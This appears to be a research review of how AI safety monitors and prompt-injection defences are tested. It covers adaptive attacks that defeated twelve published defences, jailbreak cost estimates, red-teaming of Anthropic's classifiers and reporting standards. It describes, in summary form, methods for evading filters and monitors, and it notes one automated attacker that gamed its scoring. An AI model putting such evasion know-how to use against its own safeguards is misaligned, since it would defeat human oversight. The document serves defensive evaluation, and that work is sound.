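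Huang and colleagues found a smaller gap between the two stages. Across the eight agents, 52.4% of pop-up attacks got the agent to click and 17.1% achieved the attacker's goal. For GPT-4o, the figures were 83.3% and 42.3%. In WASP, GPT-4o completed at most 3.6% of attackers' goals. The websites and attacks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but GPT-4o could clearly finish an attacker's task in the right conditions.

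### Will agents stay incompetent?

Evtimov and colleagues call the low completion rates "security through incompetence". Without any attack, GPT-4o completed only 14% to 19% of a standard set of tasks on the same two websites, and o1 completed 21%. An agent that usually fails at ordinary tasks will often fail at an attacker's tasks too. GPT-4o-mini's 0% in the table is particularly weak evidence of security. Attacks diverted the agent in more than half of the cases, and it completed less than a third of the users' tasks, which the researchers had chosen to be easy.

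This kind of protection may disappear when developers improve the agent. In WASP, o1 was the best at ordinary tasks and also completed the most attacks. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) tested agents that control robots and found the same pattern within a single model. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72% of the time when the model used little reasoning, 75% with a medium amount and 94% with a lot. The effect was weaker for injected instructions, which succeeded 82% to 91% of the time across all settings. Most of the increase therefore probably came from other attacks, such as harmful requests from the user.

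An agent can also fail to complete an attack because it is cautious about vague instructions. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no attack succeeded under the default instructions, but the agents had often put off payments whose details were unclear. Instructions to act more independently made them less likely to put off these payments. A developer could add such instructions to please customers and lose the protection without noticing.

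An agent can also have a low attack completion rate because it ignores the injection, rather than because it is incompetent. Each web agent that Huang and colleagues tested completed at least 41% of ordinary tasks when nobody attacked it. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely took the first step towards the attacker's goal. For every type of web page attack, they clicked in at most 5.4% and 2.3% of cases, respectively. Their low completion rates are better evidence of security than those in WASP, because the security of an agent that ignores the injection doesn't depend on the agent making a mistake later.

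## When does a test make a monitor look stronger than it is?

A low attack success rate may only show that the tester didn't try the attacks that work. The tester may have used a fixed set of old attacks, or searched for new ones with too little effort or skill. The rules of the test may also have excluded tactics that real attackers use, or the attacks may have resembled those the developers used to train the monitor.

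### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A static test set is a fixed collection of attacks, often ones that worked against some earlier system. An adaptive attack is one the tester designs or adjusts against the monitor under test. Static sets take little effort to use and make defences easy to compare. *AgentSecBench* (2026) gives every defence the same tasks with the same planted instructions, because a comparison would mean little if one defence faced stronger attacks than another. It leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns.

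Static attacks also go out of date. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates new prompt injections against each defence, includes results for a standard static attack, which succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tried 1,054 injection cases on an undefended Qwen model, and none worked. A monitor that never flagged anything would get a nearly perfect score in either test.

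According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), static benchmarks measured resistance to known attacks, but people misinterpreted the results as resistance to attackers.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The best-known evidence comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), in which Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three of the defences add instructions to the model's prompt, three train the model to resist attacks, four are separate filters, and two rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

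For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best. Some attacks used gradients, some used a language model trained on the results of its own attempts, and others used a language model to revise earlier attempts. The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Attack success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although the rates originally reported for most of them were near zero.

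Several of the tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while reading text that may contain an attacker's instructions. Two of the prompting defences were Spotlighting, which marks off trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

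The 1% figure came from using Spotlighting with a model that its developers had already trained to resist injections. The table covers two ordinary models, and its last column shows the share of ordinary tasks that the Gemini agent completed.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
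| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence. The adaptive search was also less successful against this model than against others, though Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would eliminate the difference.

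PIGuard was the hardest filter to evade with either model, but the Gemini agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard, down from 74% without it. Many successful injections read like routine office messages, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also flag harmless messages. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

The other defences did no better. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the reported attack success rate was 2% under static attacks and 96% under the adaptive search. Circuit Breakers, which trains models to resist jailbreaks, failed every time. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different request and checks whether it still takes the same actions. On a Llama model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when they ignored this check and 95% when they accounted for it.

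Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to make sure none had merely fooled the scoring. One of their automated attackers had in fact learned to get high scores by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it. They also warn that the figures may not be comparable across defences, because they followed each original paper's test procedure. Every row in the table uses AgentDojo, but the Protect AI figures leave out tasks that this filter made impossible.

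The study also skipped defences that set the agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text. In most of the chosen scenarios an injection could not have changed such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail. The 12 defence failures are therefore not evidence against this type of defence, though Nasr and colleagues note that it suits only some tasks.

### Searches that miss working attacks

An adaptive attack can fail because its search was too weak. Dhouib and colleagues trained agents to behave as if injections weren't there, which cut the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks on a Gemma model from 39.5% to 1.0%. They then tried an adaptive attack that learns from its own successes. For most combinations of model and defence, it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. These runs could have been reported as an adaptive success rate of zero, but Dhouib and colleagues don't treat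 them as evidence of robustness and limit their claims to static attacks.

Even a search that finds some attacks may miss many others. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign with a small Qwen model, and its adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71%, 89% and 96% against the same three defences. The models and tasks were different, but the lower figure is surprising because it comes from 40 cases the researchers had selected as vulnerable. That selection also exaggerates the gap between static and adaptive results, since the static rate covers all 420 cases.

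Nasr and colleagues compared their automated search with people on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, and people collectively succeeded on all 29. A test that used only the search would have counted nine scenarios as secure. The comparison favours the people, since up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Among participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded on 75%.

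Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) also found that skill made a large difference. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research non-profit FAR.AI, they built jailbreaks from combinations of 67 known techniques. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one field, such as chemical weapons or hacking. Of 1,000 random combinations, 6.3% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 1.8% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of 500 combinations guided by experts, 77% were universal against Grok 4.5 and 46.2% against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

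Strong searches are expensive. In earlier research on adversarial machine learning, adaptive attacks broke more than 50 defences. Schwinn and colleagues predicted in early 2025 that such independent checks would be rarer for language models because the models cost so much to run. The study by Nasr and colleagues, many of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is an exception, but few university groups could afford to repeat it.

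### Rules that real attackers can ignore

Limits on the attacker can exclude attacks that would work, and a better search won't find them. Sec-SVM, the hardened Android detector, looked more robust than it was when researchers set the limit by counting changed features, because an attacker can add many features at once. For text, it is of little use to limit how far a prompt may differ from an original. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness tests, instead records how many queries and how much time and computation each attack takes.

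A rule can make a monitor look stronger even when it seems to make the test harder. *AutoDojo* requires every new injection to differ from all the known ones it started from, so against some weak defences its adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the static ones. A real attacker would have reused a known injection. Testers also miss working attacks when they discard unnatural prompts without searching again.

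Some defences are built on assumptions about the attacker. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examines six defences that screen or alter prompts. One of them, Erase-and-Check, deletes tokens one at a time from the end of a prompt and runs a filter on each shortened version. Suppose an attacker adds ten tokens of gibberish to the end of a harmful request, and the defence tries every deletion of up to 20 tokens. One of the shortened versions is then the plain request, so the defence is at least as likely to catch the attack as the filter is to catch the plain request. This guarantee covers any added ending of up to 20 tokens, but not a request woven into a role-play story, because no deletion leaves the plain request behind.

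For each defence, Pratap and colleagues wrote down the condition it depends on and predicted the results they would see if attacks violated that condition. They then ran 100 publicly circulating jailbreak prompts, collected from more than 40 sources, on six open-weight models, without adapting the prompts to any defence.

Without a defence, the prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time on average. With each of the five defences that handle single prompts, the average was between 10.7% and 16.0%. Erase-and-Check gave the same result whether it deleted up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt, as the researchers had predicted. A perplexity filter detected no attacks in 3,000 checks, because the prompts were fluent text. Its designers had said it was not suited to attacks written by people.

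The sixth defence monitors whole conversations. Pratap and colleagues tested it on attacks that spread a harmful request over four messages. It raised an alarm in 12.1% of the conversations where the attack succeeded and 15.1% of those where it didn't. Pratap and colleagues call the alarms in the second group false positives, but these conversations seem to have been failed attacks, which a monitor may be right to flag. The monitor's designers had reported a 93% success rate on their own benchmark, but they hadn't specified exactly when it should raise an alarm. Pratap and colleagues therefore had to choose a rule, and another might have done better.

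These failures are informative because the attacker was so weak. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, can still copy prompts from a public forum, so if those prompts get past the defence, an adaptive attacker can too. If a defence had stopped all 100 prompts, this would only have shown that it stops those 100 attacks, which people wrote without that defence in mind.

The smaller differences in the study are less reliable. For example, the success rate on one Gemma model rose from 0% to 5% with the perplexity filter, even though a filter can only block prompts. The models' answers or the judge's labels must have varied by a few points between runs. Pratap and colleagues also stress that SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in a prompt, raised the success rate on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. This increase was statistically significant by itself (p ≈ 0.03), but with 30 combinations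 of model and defence, chance alone would produce about one such result.

Four of the six models refused all 100 single prompts without any defence. Four-message attacks succeeded against those models in 5.0% to 75.7% of conversations, even with the monitor running. A test limited to one message per attack would have given all four a perfect score.

### Test attacks that resemble the training data

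A monitor can learn to recognise the attacks in its training data without learning what makes them harmful. Malware detectors had this problem when attackers gained new pieces of code to add. Tests of prompt classifiers can hide the problem because developers often combine several datasets, train on part of each and test on the rest. The test prompts then come from the same sources as the training prompts.

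*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the effect with probes trained on 18 datasets containing 105,000 prompts. On a Llama model, testing in the usual way gave an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC was 0.912, so a harmless prompt scored above a harmful one in 8.8% of pairs, up from 0.4%. Across the study's four main models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

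The probes had partly learned to tell the datasets apart. Some datasets contained only harmful prompts and others only harmless ones, so recognising the source was enough to give the right answer. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source 96.6% of the time. This experiment did not include attacks adapted to the probes, so Fomin describes it as a complement to adaptive testing.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a larger drop in accuracy between public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard, the best of ten monitors overall, fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects that the public prompts were in its training data. The study doesn't prove this, because many of the new prompts were framed as business or research requests and may have been harder. But a monitor from IBM lost only 6.5 points,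 so a good score on public prompts was a poor guide to which monitor would do best on new ones.

### Is an attacker with an unlimited budget realistic?

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that real attackers have limited budgets and attack only when it is worth the cost. On this view, a defender can deter attackers by making attacks expensive enough, even without perfect robustness. This is an objection to the approach of Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attackers plenty of computing power.

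In practice, many of their attacks took few enough queries that plenty of attackers could run them. The search on AgentDojo was limited to 800 queries per scenario. Where it succeeded against the Gemini agent, it took a median of between 13 and 46 queries, depending on the defence.

The objection applies more strongly to other parts of the study. The search received the filters' confidence scores, which an outsider would rarely see, and the training-based attacks started from a private model without safety training. The people in the competition beat every challenge with neither advantage, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked. Pratap and colleagues' attackers needed only prompts that were already public, so those defences would also have failed under realistic limits on the attacker.

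### Raising the cost and preventing evasion

Much of the dispute about budgets comes from not distinguishing a developer's claim that nobody can evade a monitor from the weaker claim that evading it is harder than it used to be.

A single valid attack disproves the first claim, as Nasr and colleagues' results do for the defences they tested. Proving the claim takes a mathematical guarantee, such as those for Erase-and-Check and for monotonic malware detectors, because no number of failed attacks is enough. Such a guarantee holds only while attackers stay within its assumptions.

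The second claim can hold even when attacks succeed, but testing it requires measuring the attacker's effort with and without the monitor. Nasr and colleagues' data give some indication of this effort. With the Gemini agent, the median number of queries before a success was 13 without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. In one competition challenge, MELON reduced the share of successful submissions against a version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, so each success took about 28 times as many submissions. With a version of GPT-5, the share rose slightly when MELON was used, from 1.9% to 2.4%.

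The 40-fold rise in the time AISI's testers needed is also evidence of how much effort an attack takes, though the time varies with the subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by an AISI researcher, Davies (2025) reports 5 hours for help with biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The testers eventually broke every system, so these times are not evidence that evasion is impossible.

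An attacker will normally choose the easiest attack that works, so making only the more difficult ones harder achieves little. Ehghaghi and colleagues measured the computation that three attacks needed to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. Moving from the smallest to the largest of three Qwen models multiplied that computation by 20 for a gradient-based attack, but by only 2.8 for an attack using ready-made templates. Running the template attack on 200 requests, with up to ten attempts at each, took an hour or less on a single GPU.

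In July 2026, Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even with expert guidance. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that an attacker would probably need to spend more than $14,000 on either of those two models, but cautions that this is not a certificate of safety. The estimate assumes that the attacker tries random combinations of FAR.AI's techniques. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the model, which might cost less, so a claim about cost can also depend on a static test.

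How much effort it takes to deter an attacker depends on who the attacker is. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe how a hypothetical developer could work this out. Testers try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how many they obtain per hour. The developer adds the time a real attacker would lose to account bans, then compares the total with estimates of how long such attackers are willing to keep trying. Most of them have no reason to try if getting past the safeguards takes longer than the model's help would save.

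Clymer and colleagues apply this argument only to individuals with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they require testers who are on average more capable than those individuals. A level of difficulty that deters such a person might not deter a well-funded group. The difficulty can also drop suddenly if somebody publishes a working jailbreak, so the developer they describe keeps testing after release, pays people who report jailbreaks, and restricts access to the model if repairs take too long.

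## How should robustness results be reported?

Anthropic has published detailed results for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that guard its Claude models against requests for help with weapons. These results are easy to misread because the best-known figures come from different versions. The version that withstood thousands of hours of human attacks also refused almost half of ordinary traffic. A later version refused few ordinary requests, but the evidence of robustness Anthropic published when announcing it came from automated tests.

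### One approach for ten questions

In the 2025 paper that introduced the classifiers, Sharma, Tong and colleagues set out to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as approaches that reliably get detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of harmful questions in a field. They assumed an attacker with no expertise who wants to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This attacker would need help with many steps and couldn't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works only on an occasional question would be of little use.

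Testers received ten forbidden questions and had to find one approach that got answers to all of them. A language model scored each answer against a list of key points taken from the answers of a model without safeguards. An answer passed if it scored at least half as much as the average answer from the model without safeguards.

An approach that got answers to eight of the ten questions would have counted as universal under the 75% standard that Timm and colleagues used, but not under Anthropic's.

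Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, objected that a partial jailbreak, which answers only some of the questions, would also reveal worrying gaps. The paper includes partial results. None of the testers' 113 reports answered all ten questions, but nine answered more than six. When an answer had to match the full detail of an unguarded model's answer, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports. At the half-detail standard, only four reports answered the hardest question, while over 30 answered the easiest. An attacker who needs one particular answer may therefore succeed even if no universal jailbreak exists.

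The partial results may also overstate the harm, because testers did best by exploiting the scoring. They either reworded questions until the questions were nearly harmless or got very long answers that happened to mention many of the key points.

### Testers, hours and exclusions

Anthropic recruited the testers through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay people to find security flaws. Of the 405 people invited, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked. The researchers described the system's design to the testers and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. For most of the programme, testers could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed, which is more feedback than a real attacker would get.

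Anthropic's headline figure is that testers spent over 3,000 hours attacking its classifiers. The researchers' best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. That estimate is the total for all testers, or about 26 hours per active person, so it doesn't show that the classifiers would withstand one person who spent 3,000 hours on them.

Sharma and colleagues excluded 28 reports as not applicable. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a software fault that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged an answer. Excluding it makes sense for a claim about the classifiers but would be a mistake for a claim about the whole system, since an attacker could have exploited the same fault. The researchers recommend testing the surrounding software as well.

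The prototype these testers attacked refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell such a system to the general public, so the test shows that strong protection was possible, but not at an acceptable false positive rate.

### Automated tests of a more practical version

Sharma and colleagues then built cheaper classifiers that allowed more harmless topics and blocked questions about chemical weapons. They tested these with jailbreak prompts that combined known techniques, some of which the training data had not included. According to Anthropic's announcement, the prompts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% with them. (The announcement mentions 10,000 prompts, while the paper describes a held-out set of 5,681.)

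In a random sample of 5,000 conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreak prompts while keeping false positives below set limits, such as a rise of 0.5 points on multi-turn WildChat conversations.

These figures can be reported together because they describe the same classifiers. The 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, so combining them with the 0.38 points would describe a system that neither test covered.

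The researchers ran a random tenth of the prompts from the human test on an improved version of the classifiers that covered the original topics. This version let through fewer attacks than the prototype and refused only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. But the testers had written those prompts to get past the prototype, so this was a static test of the improved version. The paper warns that the results may not be representative.

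### What the public trial changed

In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a version of the system for a week, using eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, over 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case.

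The trial used different questions from the first test, so it doesn't contradict the result for the prototype. But it shows that "no universal jailbreak found" doesn't accurately describe Constitutional Classifiers in general. A team of two people found the universal jailbreak in less than a week, not 3,700 hours.

Anthropic points out that the trial was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also kept the classifiers fixed, but in normal use it could update them and investigate suspicious accounts. On the other hand, it announced the cash prizes only on the third day, and a longer trial might have produced more successes.

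Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first question, the same as the number of participants. If the count leaves out everyone who failed that question, four in 339 overstates the success rate among those who tried. The grader also refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimates that rerunning the grader would have changed 0.26% of all results, and it regraded the submissions of the two people who had passed seven questions but not the eighth.

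### Rates from a handful of successes

Cunningham and colleagues reported how many serious vulnerabilities testers found per thousand attempts against the next generation of classifiers. A vulnerability counted as serious if one attack got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded answer. Dividing by the number of attempts lets readers compare systems that were tested different amounts. The last column shows how much computation each system uses relative to the older design.

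| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Traffic refused | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One filter that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheap filter, then a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a filter | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

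The last system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on a single serious vulnerability. If the system were no more robust than the first one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time if attempts are independent. A 95% confidence interval for the last system's rate runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the first system's rate. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and the payments partway through. The data suggest that robustness improved but don't establish it. The reduction in computation is much more certain because it doesn't depend on rare events.

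Cunningham and colleagues also report that the one success took 30 hours, the highest minimum discovery time of any system. But the minimum of 13 discovery times tends to be lower than a single discovery time, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

The choice of baseline affects the false positive comparison too. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, a reduction of almost 90%. The reduction is about a third when compared with their own version of the older design, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Both intermediate systems refused less traffic than the final one.

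No tester in the programme found a universal jailbreak for the third system in the table. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. "None found in 569,000 attempts" was therefore correct for the programme, but it did not mean that none existed.

### What official guidance recommends

The UK's AI Security Institute has published *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, together with a template for developers. In a summary, AISI sets out five steps, in which developers state what their safeguards must achieve, describe the safeguards, document evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and justify their conclusion that all this is sufficient. The evidence can include attacks by human testers, static tests and automated attacks. AISI recommends that outsiders gather or assess some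 of this evidence, and sees value in publishing the final justification, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

Anthropic's publications fit the evidence step well. They describe the attacker, combine several kinds of test and report failures. Outside organisations, including AISI, also attacked versions of the system. The final step is harder, because a reader who knows that testers found 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts still doesn't know whether that rate is low enough to release a model.

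The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* discusses which measurements of a safeguard should count and what thresholds a developer should set for a given level of risk. It proposes using the method of Clymer and colleagues, which converts the testers' effort into an estimate of how many real attackers the safeguards would deter. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more cautious. It says that testers can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

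The same document recommends giving testers extra advantages, because real attackers may try much harder than testers do. Testers might get full knowledge of the safeguards or face a monitor with looser thresholds. Both are reasonable ways to look for weaknesses, but a success rate measured with looser thresholds applies to a weaker monitor than the one in use, so readers need to know that the thresholds were changed.

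Clymer and colleagues also set conditions for the testers. Payment should depend on success that matches the threat model, so if the company bans accounts, testers must get harmful answers without being banned. Experts should adjust the results for illegal methods that testers can't use. The developer shouldn't train the safeguards on the testers' attacks, except to repair specific flaws. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues' automated tests used only attacks from people whose attempts had never been part of the classifiers' training data.

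### Relating success to the attacker's computation

A single success rate doesn't show how the rate changes as the attacker puts in more effort. In an example from Ehghaghi and colleagues, one model complies with a harmful request immediately, while another refuses nine times and complies on the tenth attempt. If the attacker is allowed ten attempts, both models have an attack success rate of 100%.

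Their alternative in *Risk Under Pressure* is to plot risk against computation. For a budget of λ queries, R(λ) is the share of harmful requests on which the attack has succeeded, and C(λ) is the average computation spent on each request, counting only the queries up to the first success. Calculating both for budgets of up to ten queries produces a curve. The main summary figure is

C@0.5 = the smallest C(λ) for which R(λ) ≥ 0.5,

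or the computation needed to succeed on half of the requests. If the attack never gets that far, the figure is infinite.

The researchers compared a small Qwen model with a version given extra safety training. The table gives the results for three attacks, with C@0.5 in trillions of arithmetic operations.

| Attack | Success in ten queries, original | Success in ten queries, safety-trained | C@0.5, original | C@0.5, safety-trained |
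|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 86% | 83% | 21.2 | 24.5 |
| PAIR (rewriting by a model) | 98% | 75% | 31.3 | 44.8 |
| GCG (gradient-based search) | 36% | 67% | Never reached | 189.0 |

The extra training somewhat increased the computation needed for the two less demanding attacks but left the model more vulnerable to GCG, the gradient-based one. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that this is because the training used natural-language prompts, which look nothing like the strings that GCG finds. The computation needed also varied by category of harm. For the safety-trained model, template attacks needed about five times as much computation to reach 50% for harassment, the most demanding category, as for cybercrime, the least demanding.

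Attacks with similar success rates can have very different costs. Across the three Qwen models in the earlier example, the cost of template attacks rose 2.8-fold, but their success rate after ten queries fell only from 99% to 94%. The curve also shows whether a bigger budget would raise the success rate. For GCG attacks prepared on one model and sent to another, the success rate rose quickly and then levelled off at about 15%.

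The paper also summarizes results by average efficiency, which it defines as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of computation. That formula gives an average risk between 0 and 1, but the published values are in risk per trillion operations, so they must have been divided by computation again. Anyone comparing new results with them should check the calculation first.

Measuring attacks by computation also leaves out human effort, which matters for attacks that people write by hand. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested chat models rather than separate monitors, and none of their attacks adapted to a particular defence. Adaptive attacks might reach a 50% success rate with less computation.

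### Finding the easiest cases to attack

An average can also hide a group of inputs that are much easier to attack than the rest. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) proposes a way to look for such inputs in image classifiers. A canary is a training image deliberately given the wrong label. Jung and Szyller chose images that another classifier nearly confused with a second class, labelled them as that class, and trained new classifiers with standard defences. For each canary whose wrong label a classifier had learned, they searched for a small pixel change that would make the classifier give the correct label.

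With one defence and canaries making up 1% of the training data, an ordinary attack succeeded on 36.8% of images, while the search restored the correct label for 91.1% of the canaries. Three defences looked about equally good by robust accuracy, which ranged from 49.8% to 52.7%, but the share of canaries restored ranged from 64.3% to 91.1%.

The gap between 36.8% and 91.1% doesn't cleanly compare easy and average cases, because an ordinary attack pushes the classifier away from the correct label, while the canary search pushes it back towards one, which may be easier. When Jung and Szyller picked canaries at random in a further experiment with the defence that scored 64.3%, the search still restored 53.9% of them, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary attack. Much of the gap therefore remained without choosing difficult images. However, the classifier had learned the wrong label for only 23%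 of these random canaries, and they may have been unusually borderline images.

The method also changes the training data, so it tests a specially trained copy of a classifier. Jung and Szyller say that its results don't cover the average case, and they tested it only on images. For language-model monitors, published results already include simpler evidence of weak spots, such as Sharma and colleagues' counts for each question and Ehghaghi and colleagues' costs for each category of harm.

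### Verdicts that change without an attack

A probe can classify the same input differently when the number format or the batch size (the number of inputs processed together) changes, because both affect how the computer rounds numbers as it calculates. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured this effect on probes that read the activations of three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes under one setting and tested them under others, using batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats.

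For probes that read the end of the prompt, accuracy never changed by more than 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of verdicts changed. For probes that read the twentieth token of the model's answer, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by an average of only 0.31 percentage points. Accuracy moved less because most of the changes cancelled out. If 14 out of 1,000 verdicts go from right to wrong and another 14 go from wrong to right, 28 verdicts have changed but accuracy stays the same.

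Most of the verdict changes came from differences in the generated text rather than directly from rounding. A tiny rounding difference can make the model choose another word, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. In one common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size led to different tokens at position 20 for 25% of inputs. At that position, 12.9% of verdicts changed when the two runs' recorded tokens had diverged, compared with 0.15% when they had matched. With a more precise 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons.

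Khatri therefore recommends reporting how often individual verdicts agree between runs and stating the settings under which the model ran. The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, with no adversary involved. Safety probes usually run at low false positive rates and face harder cases, so Khatri expects them to be more sensitive to these settings. An attack that narrowly succeeds or fails against such a probe in a laboratory may have the opposite result on a company's servers.

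### Items to report and the misreadings they prevent

Some reports are misleading simply because the test doesn't match the stated threat. Khatri and colleagues describe an attacker who disguises harmful requests through role-play and similar tricks, but their test left out adversarial prompts. Although they list adversarial robustness as future work, a reader who saw only this threat model and their best F1 score, 99.1%, could easily think they had measured it.

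The table below lists items that researchers and official bodies already recommend or include in their own reports.

| Item | Recommended or reported by | Misreading it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker and access | AISI | A result for casual users also holds for experts or insiders |
| Allowed inputs | Gilmer and colleagues | A monitor that resists small changes resists any wording |
| Payload check | Souly and colleagues | Every answer that isn't a refusal helps the attacker |
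| Adaptation | Nasr and colleagues | A monitor that stops known attacks will stop new ones |
| Budget | Ehghaghi and colleagues | Monitors with equal attack success rates are equally hard to evade |
| Threshold with false positive rate | Sharma and colleagues | A monitor that blocks almost everything is ready for use |
| Excluded attempts | Sharma and colleagues | The published count includes everything that got through |
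| Uncertainty | Sharma and colleagues for testing hours, Khatri for verdicts | An estimate is exact, or a stable average means stable verdicts |
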